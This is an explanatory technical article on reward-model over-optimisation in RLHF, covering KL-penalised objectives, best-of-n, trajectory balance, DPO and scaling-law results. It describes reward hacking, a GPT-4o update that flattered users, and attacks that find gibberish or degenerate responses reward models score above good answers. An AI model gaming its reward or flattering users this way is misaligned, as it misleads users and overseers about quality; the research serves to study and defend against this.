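# Reward-model over-optimisation and meaningless high-scoring responses in trajectory-balance and DPO training of language models

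## Reward models, reference policies and training on whole responses

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually finish its training by adjusting it towards responses that people judge to be good. People cannot judge every response that a long training run generates, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its scores instead. Because these predictions are imperfect, further training past some point can keep raising the scores while the text stops improving or gets worse. This failure is called reward-model over-optimisation, and in extreme cases the highest-scoring responses are meaningless.

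The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The model being trained in the last step is called the policy, and is treated here as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of that step.

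### From comparisons to scores

The training data is a set of comparisons in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 of the comparisons. The judgements were noisy even with close supervision. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

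To turn comparisons into scores, developers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response an even chance. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 5 to more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, averaged over the comparisons,

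loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 contributes a loss of 0.13. Ranked wrongly by the same margin, it contributes 2.13, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The reward model is usually a language model with one added layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single score for the whole response.

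The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this holds even when the added amount varies from prompt to prompt. The absolute level of a score therefore doesn't indicate quality. A response that scores 3 on one prompt may well be worse than a response that scores −1 on another, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the average for the untrained policy to zero.

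The comparisons also cover a narrow range of text. Both responses in a pair typically come from an ordinary instruction-following model, so both are more or less fluent attempts at an answer. The network can still score a string unlike anything in the comparisons, but the loss does not directly constrain that score.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The simplest way to use a reward model would be to train the policy for the highest average score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, and it is undesirable for a language model to have only one answer per prompt.

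The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and y a response drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over such responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to the text that the reward model was trained on.

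This objective has an exact solution, and much of the later argument depends on its form. Take a single prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is positive for every response the reference policy can produce, but its values do not sum to one over all responses. Call their sum Z(x), the normaliser, and define

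π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_target) − log Z(x). Only the first term depends on the policy, and it is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_target. So the best policy is π_target, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to one.

For any two responses A and B, the solution implies

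π_target(A) / π_target(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Z(x) cancels, as would any constant added to all the scores for the prompt. The policy, like the reward model, therefore depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt.

To see the effect of β, suppose a prompt has just two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and B scores one point higher. The target probability of B is 0.11 with β = 10, 0.23 with β = 1 and 0.86 with β = 0.25. The divergence from the reference policy grows from 0.07 nats at β = 1 to about 1.6 at β = 0.25. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and the reward changes which response is more likely only if the two were almost equally likely to begin with. As β decreases, the reward has more influence, and as β approaches zero the target puts all its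 probability on the top-scoring response, as in the case with no penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so whether a given β is strong or weak depends on the spread of the reward model's scores.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Their interpretation separates two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may be bad because the reward is wrong, or the training algorithm may fail to reach a good target. A meaningless response with a very high score is primarily a fault in the target, and a better optimiser would only reproduce it more faithfully. Some training methods may also add errors by failing to reach the target.

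Reaching the target is hard in practice because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens. The training methods in this field differ largely in how they avoid computing Z(x) directly.

### Best-of-n

One method needs no training at all. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score each with the reward model and keep the highest. This is best-of-n sampling. Larger n means harder optimisation against the reward model, and since the selection changes which responses come out, it defines a new policy with its own divergence from the reference. The usual formula for that divergence is

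KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking responses by score. The percentile u of one random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n there, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which gives about 10 nats, so sampling sixty times as many responses adds only about four nats.

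*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is an upper bound. If the reference policy has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula closely matches the true divergence when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is generally the case for long free-form text. Best-of-n remains a common basis for comparison. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured optimisation effort as a KL budget and used best-of-n as one of its two procedures.

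### Trajectories, fresh samples and stored ones

Methods that train the policy use terms from reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a series of actions and receives rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the new state, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. The reward is typically zero at every step except the last, when it is the reward model's score for the response. A trajectory is one complete response, seen as this sequence of choices.

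A trajectory's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logs. A 200-token response in which each token has probability one half has a log-probability of about −139 nats. An objective that works on whole responses compares sums of this size with a single score.

Training is on-policy when the responses in each batch come from the current policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer takes a few gradient steps and then discards the batch. PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the default algorithm for RLHF, works this way, and Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for language models is still overwhelmingly on-policy. On-policy training is simple and avoids training on text that the policy no longer produces. However, it discards each batch almost immediately, even though generating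 responses takes a lot of compute, and in its basic form training has to wait for generation to finish.

Off-policy training uses responses from a source other than the current policy, such as an earlier version of it, another model or a human writer. The trainer usually draws its batches from a replay buffer, which stores earlier responses and their scores. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces replay buffers to Lin (1992) and their popularity to DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play video games. The term "off-policy" covers both generating responses with something other than the current policy and building training batches from stored responses. *Buffer Matters* (2026) separates these two practices, though a system can use both.

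Most algorithms have trouble learning from responses sampled from an older version of the policy. The usual fix is importance sampling, which weights each stored response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is a product of token-level ratios, so it can vary greatly for long responses. Trajectory balance, a squared-error objective on the log-probability of each whole response, doesn't need this correction. Its minimum is at the same target distribution regardless of which policy generated the training responses, as long as every response has some chance of being sampled.

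Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) built a system around this property in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. Several machines continuously generate and score responses, while another trains the policy from a shared buffer. Sampling uniformly from the buffer would be simplest, but good responses may be rare there. The trainer instead switches between recent responses and responses selected by reward. One version of this selection, reward-prioritised sampling, draws high-scoring responses more often, which makes sense if those responses are good.

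### When the high score is wrong

High-scoring responses are sometimes meaningless. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, in the same textbook, gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because some artefact of reward-model training raises the score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models can score gibberish above meaningful reference answers. How does worthless text get such high scores, and how easily does a policy find it in ordinary training?

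On-policy training uses a response with an anomalously high score for a few gradient steps, then discards it. A replay buffer can keep the response and its score for much longer, and reward-prioritised sampling selects it more often than other responses in the buffer. Does this make the policy more likely to generate worthless text, or does the reference policy's low probability for such text keep it rare regardless of how often it is sampled for training?

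Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the reference policy built into its loss, so there is no separate reward model that could score gibberish highly. Even so, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained with DPO and related methods also deteriorate as they move away from the reference policy, often before a single pass through the data is complete. This leaves open whether such methods resist meaningless text better than trajectory balance does or fail in a different way.

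## What over-optimisation is and how it has been measured

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, while the gold reward, the score that stands for true quality, stalls or falls. To detect it, researchers need both scores for the same responses. Human judgements would be the natural gold reward, but one experiment needs far more of them than researchers can usually afford, so most studies use a larger reward model instead.

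Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation more narrowly, using the word only when the gold reward falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the same condition as the formal definition of reward hacking, a broader term for exploiting flaws in a reward. Neither definition includes a policy whose gold reward has only levelled off.

The usual test for overfitting does not detect over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so researchers can detect overfitting by applying the same metric to held-out data. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised policy has become better at earning proxy reward. Its scores can keep rising on new prompts too. Because the metric itself is wrong, researchers need a different one to detect the problem.

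### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest kind, occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in that score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate will probably be less exceptional in ability than in height.

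Gao and colleagues worked out the simplest case. Let X be the gold reward and Z independent noise, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope of the regression line of gold on proxy. It equals the covariance of X with X + Z, which is Var(X), divided by the variance of the proxy. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, the slope is one half, so a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected gold reward of 4. If the noise has nine times the variance of the gold reward, the slope is 0.1. Because the slope is still positive, noise of this kind makes the expected gain in gold reward smaller than the gain in proxy score but cannot make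 the expected gold reward fall as the proxy score rises.

So a noisy score is not enough to cause a decline in quality. The formula is a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' claim that an eventual decline is "a structural guarantee" of optimising a flawed score. If the gold reward falls in an experiment, the proxy's errors must differ from independent normal noise in some way.

One possible difference is the size of the rarest errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can undo all the benefit of optimisation, even under a tight limit on KL. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a million. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains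 at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL of only 0.08 nats. If the policy instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same 10 points with a KL of about 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its responses are no better or worse than before, so average quality hardly changes. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound.

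El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models. When they used one model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens, but found none whose score was large enough to compensate for its tiny probability under the chat model. Both results are evidence against heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

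In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the responses into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned relationship may have been a simplification that was accurate only near the data, or the true relationship may change outside the observed range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Meaningless text with a high score fits this category well, because the comparisons contain almost nothing like it.

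In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the metric, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. A policy can still drift into gibberish without deliberate manipulation, because training increases the probability of whatever scores well.

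### The first systematic measurements

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before Gao and colleagues measured it carefully in 2022. As their gold reward, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. They took 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

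Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Results on single prompts were much more erratic. In one run on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. The selected responses could be wrong or odd, but they were readable English because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the reference policy writes.

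Two formulas fitted the averaged gold reward well. With d = √KL,

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty β.) For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

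With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward on the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.0 when KL is 4 nats, or n is about 150. Increasing n 400-fold to 60,000 lowers the gold reward to 0.66, which loses about a third of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results accurately up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they expect it to fail near that point.

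The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and a to a regressional Goodhart effect. They attribute the downturn, governed by b, mostly to extremal Goodhart effects. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not separate the two kinds of error.

Larger proxies were more robust, with the coefficient b falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew, while in reinforcement learning a hardly changed. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

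Gao and colleagues' experiments with KL penalties bear on the hope that the reference policy protects against worthless text. Most of their PPO runs had no penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL from the reference policy, but its gold reward at that KL was no better. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the training early would. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert states, without citing an experiment, that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL.

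The gold reward model only approximates what people want, and the experiment does not measure that gap. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may share some errors. Any shared error would raise both scores together and make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Why does the square root of KL appear in these curves? Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, traced it to a general limit. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then for any policy

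gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, a policy at 2 nats can gain at most 2 points, and a policy at 8 nats can gain at most 4. The limit depends on the spread of the scores, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

This leaves out the data behind the proxy. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

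√min(log M, K).

Their theory models the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, and assumes that a fraction p of the responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, one from the KL budget and one from the data.

For the KL budget, a standard inequality limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. Here, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the same limit as Mroueh's.

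The data sets a ceiling because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Choosing a response that appears in none of them brings no expected gain, since the data gives no reason to think it better than average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared responses that suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so this ceiling is about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The lower of the two ceilings applies.

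Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals a complete ranking. Their proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that the data does not cover gets an average score. With this proxy, a larger KL budget never lowers the expected gold reward. The fall in gold reward seen with ordinary reward models must therefore come from errors that this proxy does not make, such as scoring unfamiliar text very highly.

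The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the Llama family. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy. They optimised either with best-of-n or by reweighting the sampled responses by exp(reward/β), which approximates the exact target distribution. They recorded the peak gold gain for ten values of M and fitted four formulas, each with two free parameters. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each formula explains, for four of their ten settings. In the noisy settings, random errors flipped about a third of the labels.

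| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rules out growth proportional to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest, so the argument for √(log M) depends partly on the theory.

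Extra comparisons raise the limit on gold reward very little. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by log 10, which is 2.3 nats. If a developer goes from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000, with p = 1 for simplicity, log M rises from 10.3 to 12.6, and the limit √(2 log M) rises from 4.5 to 5.0 standard deviations of gold reward, or 11%. Doubling the limit would require raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. For best-of-n, 2.3 nats is the difference between n samples and 10n samples. The safe number of samples therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, even though the quality gained from them grows very slowly.

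The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, and the real ones were somewhat skewed. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policy, which is a more important limitation for the present question. They only selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already generated. Text too improbable to appear in 8,192 samples, which includes most gibberish, therefore could not affect the results.

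### How proxy error turns into lost quality

The √KL limit is generally not exact unless the rewards are normally distributed. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced it with an equation that holds for any distribution of rewards, using the target distribution of the KL-penalised objective. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π_target and rearranging gives, for every response,

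r(x, y) = β · log(π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Averaged over responses from π_target, the right-hand side is β·KL(π_target ‖ π_ref) + β·log Z(x). Averaged over responses from π_ref, it is −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π_target) + β·log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes Z(x):

gain = β · [KL(π_target ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_target)].

The earlier two-response example confirms this. At β = 1, the probability of the response that scores one point higher rises from 0.10 to 0.23, so the average reward rises by 0.13. The two divergences are 0.07 and 0.06, which also add up to 0.13.

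The same algebra shows what an error in the proxy does. Let e(y) be the proxy reward of a response minus its gold reward. Dividing the target distribution for the proxy by the target distribution for the gold reward gives

π_proxy(y|x) / π_gold(y|x) = exp(e(y)/β) / C,

where C is a constant for the prompt. If the reward model overrates one response by 2 points relative to another, the odds between them shift by a factor of 7.4 at β = 1, about 3,000 at β = 0.25 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a modest scoring error into an enormous change in probability.

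Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the gold reward lost by using a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. Strictly, it is the relative weight of the overrated responses that grows exponentially. If gold rewards have a fixed range, the loss cannot exceed that range, and it levels off once overrated responses take up nearly all the probability. The authors did not test this part of the theory experimentally, but it describes the exact optimum, which trajectory balance also targets. A method that reaches this optimum more reliably is therefore still subject to the full error.

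### Why KL and accuracy are poor yardsticks

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Later work suggests that accuracy on fixed data can be a poor guide to robustness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models judging which of two stories was better. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. Proxy judges that reasoned in writing before answering agreed with it more often than proxy judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced policies with a higher peak gold rating.

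One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803, calculated from pairwise contests, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge finished at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they had been trained, so the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the drop. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

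KL has a different weakness, which is that it can mislead when used to compare methods. It orders the stages of a single method's run sensibly and gives smooth curves, but methods differ greatly in how much KL they use for the same gain in reward. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to over-optimise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the reward reached at each KL on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores each response against others for the same prompt) fell well below it. At equal KL, a PPO policy has usually gained less reward than a best-of-n policy, and it may look less over-optimised only because optimisation has not gone as far. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-n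 looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

This is because KL measures every change in the policy, whether or not it affects quality. If the reference policy uses two equivalent opening phrases equally often and the trained policy always uses one of them, the KL is 0.69 nats and the text is no better or worse. Yet, as in the heavy-tail example, a kind of worthless response can go from one in a million to one in a hundred with a KL of only 0.08 nats. Because a policy with a low KL can still produce worthless responses regularly, a comparison between trajectory balance, DPO and PPO has to measure gold reward directly and count worthless responses separately.

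## Meaningless responses that reward models score highly

A response is adversarially high-scoring if a reward model scores it above good answers to the same prompt, even though a human would immediately see that it is poor or meaningless. "Adversarially" describes the effect on the score and does not imply intent.

The definition excludes readable answers that exploit a bias, the best-known example being length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after PPO in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward. Flattery is another example. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, shipped on 25 April 2025, that made the model endorse nearly anything a user wrote. OpenAI withdrew it three days later, although the company's metrics had looked good during training. Human raters often choose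 long or flattering answers, so the reward model learns from their comparisons to overrate them. A policy also produces slightly longer or more flattering answers in almost every batch, so it can drift in that direction by small steps. Neither explanation applies to gibberish, because raters almost never see it and an ordinary policy almost never writes it.

Random text does not usually meet the definition either, because reward models generally score it low. The definition also excludes good answers that merely look odd. For example, the sentence about potholes in Gao and colleagues' riddle example looked odd, but its gold reward was good.

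### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues searched for obvious gibberish that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They also attacked a related model built on Qwen3-8B.

An attacking language model learned through reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its only feedback and no KL penalty. A fixed re-encoding between the two models changed the text that each of the attacker's tokens stood for. The attacker's fluent sentences therefore reached the reward model as nonsense, which let the search cover text that a language model would hardly ever write. One version of the re-encoding looked up the attacker's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffled a vocabulary that both models shared.

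The attackers trained on 10,000 prompts from real user conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each. For comparison, the researchers scored one GPT-5 answer per prompt and sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random.

| Reward model | Responses | Mean score | Scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
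| Llama | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% |
| Llama | Optimised, other vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Llama | Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen | GPT-5 answers | +8.12 | – |
| Qwen | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Qwen | Optimised, other vocabulary | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Qwen | Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The two reward models use different scales, so scores should only be compared within the same model. On the Llama model, the stronger attack averaged 26.3 points above GPT-5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to predicted odds of about 260 billion to one that people would choose the gibberish over GPT-5's responses. The lowest of the eight scores for each prompt still averaged +42.78, so a few lucky outputs do not explain the high average.

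One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This text scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

Being unfamiliar is not enough for text to score highly. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on both models. With the shuffled vocabulary, the attacker's responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama model before any training, and only nine of 800 scored higher than GPT-5's. High scores appeared only as training went on, so they depend on particular patterns that the attacker had to find.

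For the Llama model and the attack that used the other vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also cut some of the successful responses short and scored the pieces. At every length tested up to 1,792 tokens, the pieces had a lower mean score than GPT-5's answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean jumped from about +7 to above +30. They conclude that the extreme score depends on the length of the sequence. The result may partly reflect the search, which optimised only the scores of complete responses.

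This study calculates its success rate by comparing scores, without human raters. The evidence that the responses are worthless comes from the published examples, which leave little doubt, and from the re-encoding, which destroys the meaning of whatever the attacker wrote.

### Poor responses found through disagreement between reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched without re-encoding, so their attacker had to write the text that the reward model scored. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above the average ordinary response and that a second reward model, used as a rough check on quality, scores as low as possible.

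Adv-RM assumes that two reward models tend to disagree about text unlike their training data. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model and two proxies that differed only in the random order of their training data. On ordinary responses, disagreement between the proxies had almost no correlation with gold reward (−0.05). On Adv-RM's responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a poor response only when it is large.

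In the same synthetic setting, success depended heavily on the details of the objective. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced this to 16%, and removing the requirement for an above-average target score reduced it to zero.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the attack's response above a comparison response but a judge preferred the comparison. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts. The last column of the table gives the human judges' verdict on a baseline, an ordinary policy trained against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

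| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Prolonged ordinary training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to text without punctuation. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' token strings, these responses are mostly readable, but a person would still reject them quickly. A response whose only fault is missing punctuation, the mildest of the three, is a borderline case under the definition.

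The attacks transferred weakly at best from one reward model to another, so each model's errors seem to be largely its own. Adv-RM would miss a response that both of its reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The Llama 405B judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, where people confirmed 83%. Language-model judges can apparently make some of the same mistakes as reward models, and a study that relies on them may undercount worthless responses. (Bukharin and colleagues went on to use the attacks as training data for sturdier reward models.)

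### Whether ordinary training finds such text

Both searches prove that reward models can give very high scores to bad text, but not that a normal training run would find that text. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had no KL penalty, and the re-encoding turned its fluent sentences into gibberish. An ordinary policy's text reaches the reward model unchanged, so the policy would have to write the gibberish itself to earn the same score.

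On-policy training can reinforce only responses that the policy has already produced. Suppose a policy gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1. A four-token response would then appear about once in 10,000 samples, so a run that samples 120,000 responses would produce it about 12 times even if the policy never changed. A 2,048-token response would have a probability of 10^−2048. Even if many strings of gibberish that long score well, the policy has no realistic chance of producing a complete one by luck.

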